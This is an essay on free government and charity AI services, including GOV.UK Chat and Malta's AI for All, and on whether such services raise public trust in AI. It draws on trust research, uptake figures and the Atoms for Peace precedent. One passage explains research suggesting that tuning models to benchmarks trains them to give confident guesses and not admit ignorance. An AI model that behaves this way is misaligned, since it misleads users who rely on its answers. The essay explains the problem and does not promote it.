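# Free AI Help in Medicine, Law, Tutoring and Government Services, and Whether It Builds Public Trust

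## What are public-service AI deployments, and what does trust in them mean?

A public-service AI deployment is a free AI service for a need that public or charitable bodies usually meet, such as health, legal help, schooling or benefits advice. Governments, charities and some AI companies run these services. Many are chatbots that give written replies to questions typed in ordinary words. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on 200 government uses of AI, and the largest group, 45 of them, concerned the design and delivery of public services.

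Some backers of these services think that people who get useful answers about childcare or tax will also come to trust AI more. Testing that idea requires distinguishing trust from popularity and accuracy, because people can like a service that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is accurate.

### Three kinds of deployment

The services differ in what they draw on and in who reads the output:

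- A general chatbot that a state pays for. Residents get a commercial product and can ask it about anything, as in Malta's scheme.
- An assistant limited to official content. GOV.UK Chat, in the British government's phone app, answers only from guidance on the government's website.
- A tool for a professional or adviser who serves the public. In France's Services Publics+ platform, AI transcribes speech and helps with drafting, and according to the OECD officials keep control of final decisions.

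The practical difference is who can catch a mistake. With a general chatbot, usually only the user can. An assistant limited to official content can at least link each answer to its source page. With a professional's tool, a trained person can review the output before anyone acts on it. The underlying technology may be the same. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance page, states that the app uses the language model behind Claude, the general chatbot of the American company Anthropic.

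All of these tools provide information, but governments also use systems that make decisions or come close to making them. The standard example is a program that scores benefit claims for likely fraud. A high score can trigger an investigation or hold up a payment, and the claimant may never learn that software was involved. A claimant can't ignore the score the way a parent can ignore a chatbot's answer they doubt.

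Evidence about one kind of system is therefore a poor guide to the other. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who saw AI described as handling routine tasks with tangible benefits trusted government somewhat more than those who read about purely human management, but descriptions that highlighted the tensions in delegating to AI lowered trust. The boundary between the two kinds of system may also shift. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds GOV.UK Chat, wrote in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it was experimenting with AI that completes tasks on a user's behalf.

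### Why a language model can be wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which sequences of words are likely. It answers a question by building a reply piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Likely text is often true, since much of what people write is correct, but it can also be false. The model may therefore hallucinate, which means presenting false or invented content as fact.

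In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns the patterns of its text. Suppose someone mixes true statements half and half with random false ones and uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that, roughly,

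rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting,

less some correction terms that are small in the cases that matter here. Spelling has a pattern, so a model sorts it well and rarely misspells. A stranger's birthday has none, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text itself contains no errors.

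That result applies to the model straight after pretraining. It does not make hallucination inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. The second part of the explanation concerns post-training, when developers refine the model's behaviour. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to score well on such tests are training them to give confident guesses instead of admitting ignorance.

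A language model can't infer the income limit for free childcare from general patterns, as it can a spelling rule, because only the regulation sets the number. Outdated figures also stay online for years. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds passages in a chosen set of documents and the model then answers from them, helps but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work in which models relied on whether a statement had appeared in their training text instead of on the premise they were given. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report still found confident wrong answers "at significant rates" in leading models, as Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* noted.

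Some bad answers are incomplete rather than hallucinated. GDS reported that when assessors marked GOV.UK Chat's answers as inaccurate, it was often because the answer covered only part of the question. An incomplete answer can lose a parent money as easily as a made-up one.

### Trust, and whether it is deserved

From here on, trust means willingness to depend on someone or something when you have something to lose if they let you down. This shortens a definition from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which was written about people in organisations. The original definition centres on vulnerability, so trust is involved only when there is something to lose.

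Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so an employer may sensibly trust an analyst with figures but not with an important client. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Someone can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, a worker might think his mentor is brilliant and principled but still not admit a mistake to her, because she has no particular attachment to him.

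Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have benevolence or integrity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, among which she includes firms and government bodies. Nguyen replies in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that a climber does trust her rope, in the sense that she has stopped asking whether it will hold. The dispute matters little here, because every public chatbot has an organisation behind it whose motives people can ask about.

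In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the Houses of Parliament, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill called increasing trust in general "a stupid aim". Her example is the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings and were ruined. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. If she is right, it is good for a chatbot to increase public trust in AI only if the AI deserves that trust.

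*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust beyond the machine's capabilities. The review's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its crew left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours. Distrust is the opposite error, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

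Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. Someone with highly specific trust trusts some functions of a system more than others. For example, a user might accept a chatbot's answer about where to apply for a benefit but check its answer about who qualifies. This would serve the user better than trusting or distrusting the chatbot as a whole.

### Four objects of trust

A parent who earns close to the income limit might ask the government app, "How can I apply for free childcare?", the question GDS used in a picture to show what GOV.UK Chat does. If the reply wrongly ruled the parent out, the family could lose real money by not claiming its funded hours. MadeForMums' *New GOV.UK AI tool launches to help parents check childcare funding* reported that more than 100,000 eligible families in England were already not taking up theirs.

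Trust applies most immediately to a single answer. A parent may wonder whether a figure is right and whether it applies to their family, and has some reason to. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) relayed a report in The Times that the tax expert Dan Neidle had received misleading responses in testing, including wrong guidance on the thresholds for tax-free childcare. The parent can check the answer by following the link beneath it.

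After one good answer, the parent may begin to trust the service as a whole and return with a question about maternity pay or a first mortgage. One good answer is weak evidence about a tool that covers about 80,000 pages of guidance, though most users start with less.

The parent may also trust or distrust the organizations behind the service, which include at least GDS, which runs GOV.UK Chat, and Anthropic, which built the model. The parent may have a firm opinion of the government and none of Anthropic, or the reverse. Benevolence and integrity matter most at this level, where the parent may wonder whether the government wants them to have the money and what will happen to the information they typed.

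The last object of trust is AI in general, which includes chatbots on hospital websites, software that screens job applications, and many other systems unrelated to childcare.

Trust can spread between these objects. Stewart and Malaga (2003), in *Links Are Everywhere*, say that trust transfer occurs when a person's beliefs about one target affect their beliefs about another because they associate the two. They expected it to work in both directions, and ran a pilot in which 52 people judged travel websites. An unknown company averaged 48.9 on their trust scale when it appeared alone, 53.6 when listed with famous companies and 45.6 when listed with other unknown ones. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences between pairs of conditions were not statistically significant, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

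GOV.UK Chat is a more direct example of trust in government leading people to overtrust a chatbot. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the credibility of the GOV.UK brand as a source of "misplaced confidence" that led some users in early tests to play down the risk of error. Some believed the answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, according to GDS's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

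To address this, the designers explained hallucination to users before they began and presented it as a limitation of all generative AI, so that users wouldn't see it as a fault specific to GOV.UK Chat. By August 2026, one of the app's three opening screens warned that AI can make mistakes (GDS, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). This approach is sensible and accurate, but it is in tension with the hope that the service will make people trust AI, because it encourages users to attribute errors to AI in general.

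That hope depends on trust in one AI service extending to AI in general, which is different from trust in government extending to a chatbot. Lee and See report that research on trust between people had found no reliable link between general trust and trust in a specific party. Distrust may spread more easily. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

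### Use, satisfaction and trust are different measurements

GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that more than 7,800 people asked GOV.UK Chat over 15,000 questions between its soft launch on 26 March and mid-May 2026. These figures measure use. Calculating uptake, the share of eligible people who use a service, would also require the number of people eligible. GDS published an accuracy score of 90% from the earlier pilots, along with a survey of app users in which 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. The survey appears small, since GDS lists 45 responses for the app study. GDS also wrote that it had measured user trust, but gave no figure for it.

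None of these figures can substitute for another. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and factors such as lack of time or the effort of using the machine affect whether trust leads to reliance. Mayer and colleagues similarly note that people can cooperate without trust when they lack alternatives. A parent may use the chatbot at eleven at night because the phone line is closed, without believing its answers. Another may trust it completely but never use it because they don't have a smartphone.

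Satisfaction has a different weakness, because a user who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one may be pleased with either. In the OECD's survey, satisfaction with administrative services was associated with trust in the civil service that was 5.4 percentage points higher. But the survey measured the two separately, and the association does not establish which came first.

Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they risk. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) did both. Participants rated how much they trusted an AI system, then played a game with it for money. Each started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. The amount sent tripled, and the AI chose how much to return. Someone who sent 60 points would finish with 130 if the AI returned 90, or with 40 if it returned nothing. The researchers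 told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points. The number of points sent is close to trust as defined above because players could lose those points, whereas they risked nothing by giving a rating. Still, risking points in a game is different from relying on AI in a matter that affects a family's childcare.

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, nearly 60% of which used surveys. They found that researchers often treat perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as interchangeable. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

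O'Neill says that sensible people, if asked whether they trust greengrocers, would answer "To do what?" Her objection to such polls applies with some force to questions about trusting AI. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, she adds that figures on general attitudes are useful to campaigners and advertisers, who want to change those attitudes, but of little help to someone deciding whom to believe.

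## Why might free public services make people trust AI?

Some backers of free AI services hope the services will lead the public to tolerate the AI industry's downsides. Others hope they will improve people's opinion of AI companies or of governments that use AI.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI has to improve health, education, public sector efficiency and the competitiveness of firms. Otherwise, he warned, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy to generate tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). One of his examples was a farmer in rural India who used an early GPT model to work through farm subsidy applications in the local language.

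Permission is weaker than trust. A town can tolerate a data centre without anyone there relying on AI for anything.

Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn, comes closer to a claim about trust. When a podcast host asked him how AI companies should deal with a backlash, he said the most substantive way was to make AI "pragmatically helpful to as many people as you can" (Every, *Reid Hoffman Makes Five Predictions About AI In 2026*, 2026). He later predicted that within a few years everyone would have a medical assistant that was "essentially free to operate", along with legal and educational ones (24/7 Wall St., *AI Will Give Everyone Free Lawyers, Doctors and Teachers Within Years*, 2026).

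A more demanding version of the argument is that AI companies should make tools for particular problems, such as a tutor that works from a pupil's own syllabus and readings, instead of concentrating on one chatbot for everything. The example to follow is NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, which answers from documents that the user uploads and has been received more warmly than most AI products. Once such tools had built trust, the companies could go on releasing more advanced models. But NotebookLM's popularity doesn't show that people trust Google's other models more.

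The OECD calls the design and delivery of services a "lower-risk entry point" for government use of AI, where the public is readiest to expect an improvement. It argues that governments can show clear value there, gain credibility, and later expand into "more sensitive or complex areas". It also says that none of this is guaranteed, and that badly managed risks could cause a backlash.

The last stage of that plan has a problem. If people trusted a program that scores benefit claims for fraud because they trusted a childcare chatbot, their trust would be based on evidence that has little to do with the program.

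### Five steps from a useful service to trust in AI

For a free service to make people trust AI more, five things have to happen:

1. People take the service up. They won't if they have never heard of it, can't get online or would sooner phone someone.
2. The service helps them. A wrong income limit doesn't help, and neither does a right one if the local nursery has no places.
3. They notice the help. A pupil who passes an exam after a year with an AI tutor may not know whether the tutor made any difference.
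4. They credit AI. A parent who gets the childcare money may thank the government instead, or their own persistence.
5. The credit spreads to AI in general or to the companies that make it. The parent may conclude only that this chatbot is good on childcare.

Losses compound over the five steps. If, for illustration, 70% of people got through each one, about 17% (0.7⁵) would get through all five, so a service with 1,000 eligible people would raise trust in AI among roughly 170 of them. Nobody knows the real rates, and people don't always need to go through every step, since someone who never used the service can hear about it from a sister who did. But the sister may also pass on a complaint, and bad news may affect trust more than good news.

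People can also skip the second step, because a confident wrong answer may raise a parent's trust as much as a right one, at least until the claim is refused. Anyone who judged the service only by its effect on trust would count both answers as successes.

AI's help is hardest to notice and credit where humans check its work best. Nadella's other example was a doctor who has more time for patients because AI transcribes the consultation and fills in the records and billing codes. The patient sees an attentive doctor and has no reason to credit AI unless someone mentions it. Even then, the patient may not be grateful. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) raised the possibility that the software would listen for reasons to reclassify a preventive visit as a more expensive one. People who use a general chatbot know that AI is helping them, but its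 mistakes also reach them without a human check.

Users may also credit the government for GOV.UK Chat's right answers and blame AI for its wrong ones. Even a fairly accurate service could then make them trust AI less.

### Why help might turn into trust

Backers tend to run together several reasons for expecting the last steps to succeed. They are worth separating because they predict different things.

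The most straightforward explanation is good performance. When an answer turns out to be right, the user has a little more reason to rely on the next one. If this is what builds trust, people who got right answers should trust the service more than people who got wrong ones, and the effect should be strongest where users can check the answers. They can soon check an office's opening hours, but they may never find out whether a chatbot's legal advice was sound. The OECD considers better performance one of the most direct ways for AI to raise trust in public institutions, but that trust could rise without improving people's opinion of AI.

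Using AI could make people trust it even if its answers aren't good, because it may come to seem less strange. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, describes a spiral in which people who trust AI use it more and people who use it trust it more. This is plausible, but it means we can't determine which came first just from a survey showing that users are more positive. And if familiarity is what matters, a free AI tutor has no advantage over a chatbot that writes birthday poems. The OECD also raises the opposite possibility, that people will see more risks in government AI as they become more aware of it.

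People might instead trust a service because they trust the institution that offers it, which is the kind of trust transfer Stewart and Malaga looked for among travel websites. A patient who trusts her hospital may give its chatbot the benefit of the doubt. This can only work where people already trust the institution. It also means that people trust the service before it has earned their trust, as happened with some early users of GOV.UK Chat. For the backers' purposes, trust then has to extend from the hospital's chatbot to AI that has nothing to do with the hospital.

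The remaining mechanism is that people see AI benefiting people like them. Nadella made a related economic argument, saying that AI's benefits have to be "much more evenly spread" for it not to be a bubble, and that it would be a warning sign if people talked only about technology firms. His interviewer, Laurence Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that AI's uses so far leaned towards educated people and educated economies. This mechanism has more to do with fairness than accuracy, so it could affect people who never use the service. It also depends heavily on who does use it, because a free tutor that mainly reached pupils who already had private tutors would be weak evidence that AI is for everyone.

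Scribner (2026) reported in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* that specific uses of AI make sceptics more trusting. This finding fits more than one of these explanations. A sceptic might come to trust an AI tool for doctors because it works or because it helps sick people, and a service designed around the first reason could neglect the second.

### Is it just public relations?

J.B. Branch, who directs AI policy work at the American consumer group Public Citizen, argued in July 2026 that technology companies are treating an accountability problem as a public relations problem. He gave three examples: Meta's academy for the tradespeople who will build its data centres, Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places young people in nonprofits to spread the use of AI, and a partnership in which OpenAI and Microsoft train teachers. He accepts that these schemes may help some people, but thinks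 they can't repair the trust that companies lost by using artists' work without permission, laying off workers and treating regulation as a threat.

Branch's examples are mostly training schemes, though a free tutor from the same companies would invite the same suspicion. The tutor may still be worth having, because a pupil can learn fractions from it whatever the company's motive. This is a better defence of the tutor than a reason to trust the company, since a gift made for profit isn't benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' sense. A company that gives away a service to improve its reputation also has a reason to publicise the successes and keep quiet about the errors.

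Gilbert and Zandermann want Britain to adopt AI faster, but they write that marketing and persuasion alone can't build justified trust. They say trust depends on confidence in the intentions behind a system and confidence that it works reliably. A free service can provide direct evidence of reliability, but it is ambiguous evidence of good intentions, since companies give things away out of both generosity and self-interest.

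### Accountability before gifts

A related objection is that trust should depend on accountability, however generous the free service. The OECD's survey offers some support for this. The strongest predictor of optimism about government AI, by far, was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. The analysis controlled for trust in the national government and the civil service, so general goodwill towards the state is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, the survey measured both opinions at the same time, and people who are relaxed about technology might well be relaxed about its regulation too.

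The objection also follows from what trust is, which is a willingness to run the risk that a service will fail. Accountability matters when that happens, whereas the benefits of a free service depend on it working. A parent who loses childcare money because of a wrong answer needs to know who will put it right. A paying customer could at least ask for a refund, but someone using a free service has no payment to get back.

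Backers can reply that accountability alone gives nobody a reason to use a service, and that officials learn how to correct mistakes by running a small service first. This seems right, but it supports offering a way to complain and appeal from the first day rather than adding one after the service becomes popular.

### Jobs, power and data centres

People may distrust AI for reasons that a free tutor doesn't address. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*, a Ukrainian round-up of American news, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that technology companies facing opposition to their data centres had begun offering job guarantees, investment in clean water and other local benefits, including $50,000 bonuses for teachers in one Louisiana parish. Such offers at least go to people who have to live with the data centres, whereas a free chatbot goes to everyone, including people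 hundreds of miles from the nearest one.

Other worries concern power. TechRadar's August 2026 opinion piece *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* reported Amodei's view that AI has a "crisis of trust" because people believe governments use it "to screw them over". A helpful tax chatbot doesn't address that worry, because the same government could run the chatbot and also use AI to watch its citizens.

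Gilbert and Zandermann distinguish between active use, where a person chooses a tool and can stop using it, and passive exposure, where AI affects them through a benefits decision or a hiring system they may not know about. Free tutors and chatbots give people experience of active use, but many fears about AI concern passive exposure. Gilbert and Zandermann found that even people with good personal experiences of AI remained concerned about what it would do to society.

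Hoffman argued that much of the blame directed at AI is misplaced. He said that old grids and tariffs explained more of the rise in electricity prices than data centres did, and that companies were still correcting hiring mistakes from the pandemic. On this view, people who find AI useful themselves might become less hostile to it. But he also expected AI's real effects on work to grow, and useful free services won't reassure people who lose their jobs to it.

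This objection weakens claims about trust more than it weakens Nadella's claim about permission. People sometimes accept a burden because they get something in return, even if they don't trust whoever imposed it. But this requires that roughly the same people receive the benefits and bear the burden.

### Should governments listen first?

Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, agrees that governments should use AI but thinks many are starting with the wrong use. Gordon, who has helped local governments consult residents for nearly two decades, says they reliably collect people's views but then do little with them. A chatbot gives such a government another way to talk to residents. "People don't trust information; they trust messengers," he writes, and messengers earn trust by listening before they speak.

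Gordon's best example, which didn't involve a chatbot, comes from Evanston, Illinois. In 2022 the city obtained health data showing that life expectancy in one mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. Before releasing the figures, the city invited residents to go through them, question them and add what they knew. Gordon reports that residents were then generally willing to work with the city on the problem instead of suspecting its data or its motives. In the Dorchester neighbourhood of Boston, where many people distrust local government, community groups are building their own chatbot, On the Porch, from sources they selected. It hasn't opened yet, so we don't know whether residents will trust a chatbot more when their neighbours chose its sources.

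A public deliberation run by the British innovation charity Nesta gives more direct, though limited, support. Participants examined Magic Notes, an AI note-taking tool for social workers, and after discussion 74% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025). At the start, only 13% were satisfied with how social care worked, but that was a different question, so the two figures don't measure how far the discussion changed anyone's mind about the tool.

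The main drawback of listening first is delay. A consultation that ends next year won't help a family that needs childcare advice this month. But a government can run a small service while it consults, as long as it is willing to change or close the service afterwards. Gordon himself says it would be misguided to deploy no new technologies at all.

### A precedent: Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would work to put atomic energy to peaceful use. The resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, was partly meant to change how people saw a feared technology by drawing attention to its benefits. The historian Peter Kuznick (2011) quotes Stefan Possony, a Defense Department consultant, who argued that people would accept the atomic bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy was also being used constructively. The historian Jacob Hamblin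 writes in *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* (Nautilus, 2021) that the government launched the campaign without a real peaceful programme in place.

Japan was a hard place to promote peaceful uses of the atom. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and 32 million people, about a third of the population, signed petitions against such bombs. The following year, American officials and the Yomiuri newspaper opened a travelling exhibition on the atom's uses in power, medicine and farming.

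Officials surveyed visitors to the exhibition in Tokyo before and after they saw it. The share who believed that the United States sincerely wanted to share its atomic knowledge rose from 41% to 53%, and support for large-scale atomic research in Japan rose from 76% to 85%, according to a telegram to the United States Information Agency (1955). Visitors answered on the spot, so the figures can't show whether the change lasted or reached people who didn't attend. A few months later, in April 1956, another American survey found that 60% of Japanese people expected nuclear energy to be "more of a curse than a boon".

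According to a classified report on the campaign cited by Kuznick, the share of Japanese people who equated "atom" with "harmful" fell from 70% in 1956 to 30% in 1958. Kuznick gives the campaign some of the credit, but also points out that Japan was short of energy and wanted to be a modern industrial power. A national before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

Hiroshima is an example of how trusted institutions can help a new technology gain acceptance. In 1955, an American congressman's proposal to build a reactor there divided the city. The exhibition that arrived in May 1956 was received more warmly, and *The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012) attributes this partly to its sponsors, which were the city, the prefecture, the university and the main local newspaper. Visitors could use a pair of mechanical hands to write the word "peace". But Moritaki Ichirō, a philosopher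 and leading campaigner for survivors of the bomb, asked what would happen to the radioactive waste and why the exhibition didn't explain it.

By August the main survivors' organisation had endorsed nuclear energy, and so had Moritaki, though he later regretted it. Zwigenberg considers the endorsement partly political, because the survivors were seeking compensation and couldn't risk alienating conservative politicians.

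Possony's hope doesn't seem to have come true in Hiroshima. In *Japan, the Atomic Bomb, and the "Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Power"* (Tanaka and Kuznick, 2011), Yuki Tanaka writes that most people in the city, including many survivors, came to welcome civilian nuclear energy but still opposed nuclear weapons. By analogy, people might welcome a free AI tutor and still object to AI in weapons or hiring. The comparison is loose, because visitors to an exhibition were judging promises about reactors that Japan hadn't built yet, whereas a pupil can find out over a school year whether a tutor is any good.

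## Who offers these services, who pays, and who takes them up?

Governments that offer the public free AI typically get it from a large technology company, which has its own reasons for supplying it. Malta's scheme is the most useful example because it is open to almost the whole country and the government has reported how many people took part.

### Malta's AI for All

In May 2026 Malta launched AI for All, which gives residents aged 14 and over a year's subscription to an AI product if they first take an online course of about two hours. According to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026), people who finish the course can choose between ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

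The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a state agency, runs the scheme, and the University of Malta developed the course in Maltese and English. Its three core modules cover the basics of AI, its everyday uses and its use in learning. According to the programme page, MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, the course will help people spot unreliable answers and decide when not to use AI. If the course works, people's trust in AI should better match how reliable it is, which would mean some of them trust it less.

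The partners describe the scheme's purpose differently. MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, said the main aim was responsible use and the subscription was only an incentive to finish the course (GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*). He had some reason not to worry about adoption, since 46.5% of the population already used generative AI, the third-highest share in Europe after Denmark and Estonia. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now heads OpenAI for Countries, the company's unit for government deals, said the scheme would "speed AI adoption".

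Before the national launch, MDIA offered the course in person with the Pastoral Formation Institute, which works with Malta's parish churches. It trained older people whom their communities already trusted to sit beside parish residents and take them through the course on a laptop. Brincat said the uptake was "very good" and that the institute asked to extend the sessions to more parishes, but he gave no numbers. The sessions fit Gordon's advice about trusted messengers. They also carry a risk of overtrust, because residents may extend their trust in the trainer to the chatbot, and the trainer can't vouch for its future answers.

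### How many people took it up?

In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people registered and began the course, and 15,839 finished it and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). The recipients amount to about 2.8% of Malta's roughly 574,000 residents.

By early November, about 32,000 of about 50,000 applicants had finished (Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). Those who finished make up about 5.6% of residents. Completions fell from around 2,300 a week in the first seven weeks to under 1,000 a week after that, as one would expect once the keenest people had signed up.

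The uptake rate is slightly uncertain because the exact number of eligible people is unknown. The 574,000 figure includes children under 14 and people without the electronic identity account required to register, but it excludes Maltese citizens abroad, who can also take part. If 500,000 people were eligible, uptake would be 6.4%.

A larger problem is that someone can complete the course, receive the subscription and never open it. The ministers' figures don't separate ChatGPT from Copilot, and they don't cover how often people use either one, whether they ask about anything important, or how many are new to AI. If 46.5% of residents already used generative AI, roughly 307,000 didn't. Even if everyone who finished the course came from that group, the scheme would have reached only about one in ten of them. The real proportion is probably lower, because existing users had the most obvious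 reason to want a paid subscription.

Even if everyone who finished the course now trusted AI more, the scheme would so far have raised trust among only about one resident in 18, plus anyone those residents had persuaded.

### Deals for schools and young people

In February 2025, Estonia's government announced AI Leap, a schools programme that would give 20,000 upper secondary students and 3,000 teachers free access to ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, from that September. THE Journal's *Estonia to Roll Out ChatGPT Edu for all Secondary Schools* (2025) reported that the state had set up a new foundation with private partners to run the programme. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the education ministry, local university researchers and OpenAI adapted the resulting app together, and that it has reached nearly all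 of the country's 154 upper secondary schools.

Estonia has also published figures on use. Apolitical, a learning network for public officials, reported that the share of teachers who had activated their accounts rose from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026, while the number who used the service each week rose from 1,456 to 3,523. If the number of eligible teachers stayed the same, a teacher with an activated account was about twice as likely to use the service in a given week in March as in December. Most of this growth in use would not show up in a count of activations, and Malta has not reported even that.

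About half of the 20,000 students were using the platform by May 2026, according to an interview with the education minister, Kristina Kallas, that Fintech Baltic relayed. She expected the rest to join over the summer, so they may have been waiting for access rather than refusing it. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, described a planned extension in September 2026 to vocational schools and new tenth-graders, covering 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers. A November notice from Eurydice, the EU's education information network, describes the programme as expanding across general and vocational education this school year.

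Other deals are narrower. The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic announced a project giving all of Iceland's teachers access to Claude for lesson planning and classroom materials, and that OpenAI signed a partnership with the Greek government that September for secondary schools and startups. We can't tell from these terms of access how many teachers in either country opened the tool.

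Malaysia, like Malta, is giving AI subscriptions directly to individuals, but only to young people. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, urged people to take up an offer of free subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 (The Star, *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM*, 2026). The government added another 100,000 in October after what it considered an encouraging response (Abd. Halim, *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*, 2026). This suggests demand for free subscriptions, but doesn't show that people use them regularly.

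### What each side gets

The state gets a product it could not easily build, and can present it as an investment in skills. Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, wants to turn an unfamiliar idea into practical help for families, students and workers. Another argument is that a country of half a million people has to compete with much larger neighbours.

OpenAI gets customers it might not otherwise reach. The Next Web argues that in mature markets the company is running out of people who will pay $20 a month on their own initiative, and that a government can bring in people who would never have looked for a subscription but may keep paying for one. Malta is an inexpensive place to test whether they will.

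The direct revenue would be tiny, though. If a tenth of the 32,000 people who finished the course chose ChatGPT Plus and kept paying for it, OpenAI would earn about $770,000 a year. Malta's example is probably worth more to the company. "Where Malta leads, I hope others will follow," Osborne said. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* describes OpenAI for Countries as selling a template, and estimates that a similar scheme for Britain's 68 million people would cost more than £10 billion a year at retail prices.

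These deals also bring companies close to the governments that regulate them. The British government signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 on improving access to government information, and its GOV.UK app now uses Anthropic's model. A ministry that has told voters a company's product is good for them will find it harder to criticise the company later, though such deals are not improper in themselves.

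OpenAI's justification is that intelligence should be a utility. In its announcement of the Malta deal, OpenAI (2026) compared it to electricity, which people can use as much as they need, where and when they need it. But electricity companies usually have a continuing duty to supply their customers, often at regulated prices, while Malta's subscriptions last 12 months and can be revoked.

### Price, data and the end of the free year

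Malta's government has not disclosed what it pays OpenAI. Darren Carabott, an opposition member of parliament, asked it to publish the agreement. On 3 November 2026 Schembri refused, saying the agreement contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Carabott read it in confidence. Illum reported that the reply did not include the agreement's value or each side's obligations.

Emerging Europe and The Next Web both put the retail value at about $130 million, which assumes that every resident takes part. At the same price of $240 a year, subscriptions for the 32,000 people who had finished by November would retail for about $7.7 million. The government probably paid less than that, since OpenAI is unlikely to have charged it the full price. Emerging Europe writes that part of a €100 million budget for digitalisation and AI has gone to the partnership, but the amount is unknown.

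Estonia has been more open than Malta about data. OpenAI and Google had to sign agreements that forbid them to train their models on students' data and require them to store it in agreed data centres, according to The Innovator. Emerging Europe found that the terms for processing, storing and training on Maltese users' questions had not been published in full. It also warned that the electronic identity requirement links usage to a national identity record. The requirement lets the state know who took the course. This doesn't mean that officials can read anyone's chats, but a resident who wants to ask about an unpaid tax bill might reasonably want a written assurance that they can't.

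The first free subscriptions will run out in May 2027. Under its terms, MDIA has no obligation to renew them or fund later periods. Brincat told GovInsider that a second year was undecided, though he was optimistic. In October 2026 Schembri announced €120 million in incentives for automation, AI and digitalisation under the 2027 budget, but these were for businesses (Illum's *Il-Gvern irid jagħmel ix-xogħol li jiddependi fuq il-ħaddiema barranin aktar għali*). Without a renewal, people will have to pay for a subscription themselves or go back to the free version of the chatbot.

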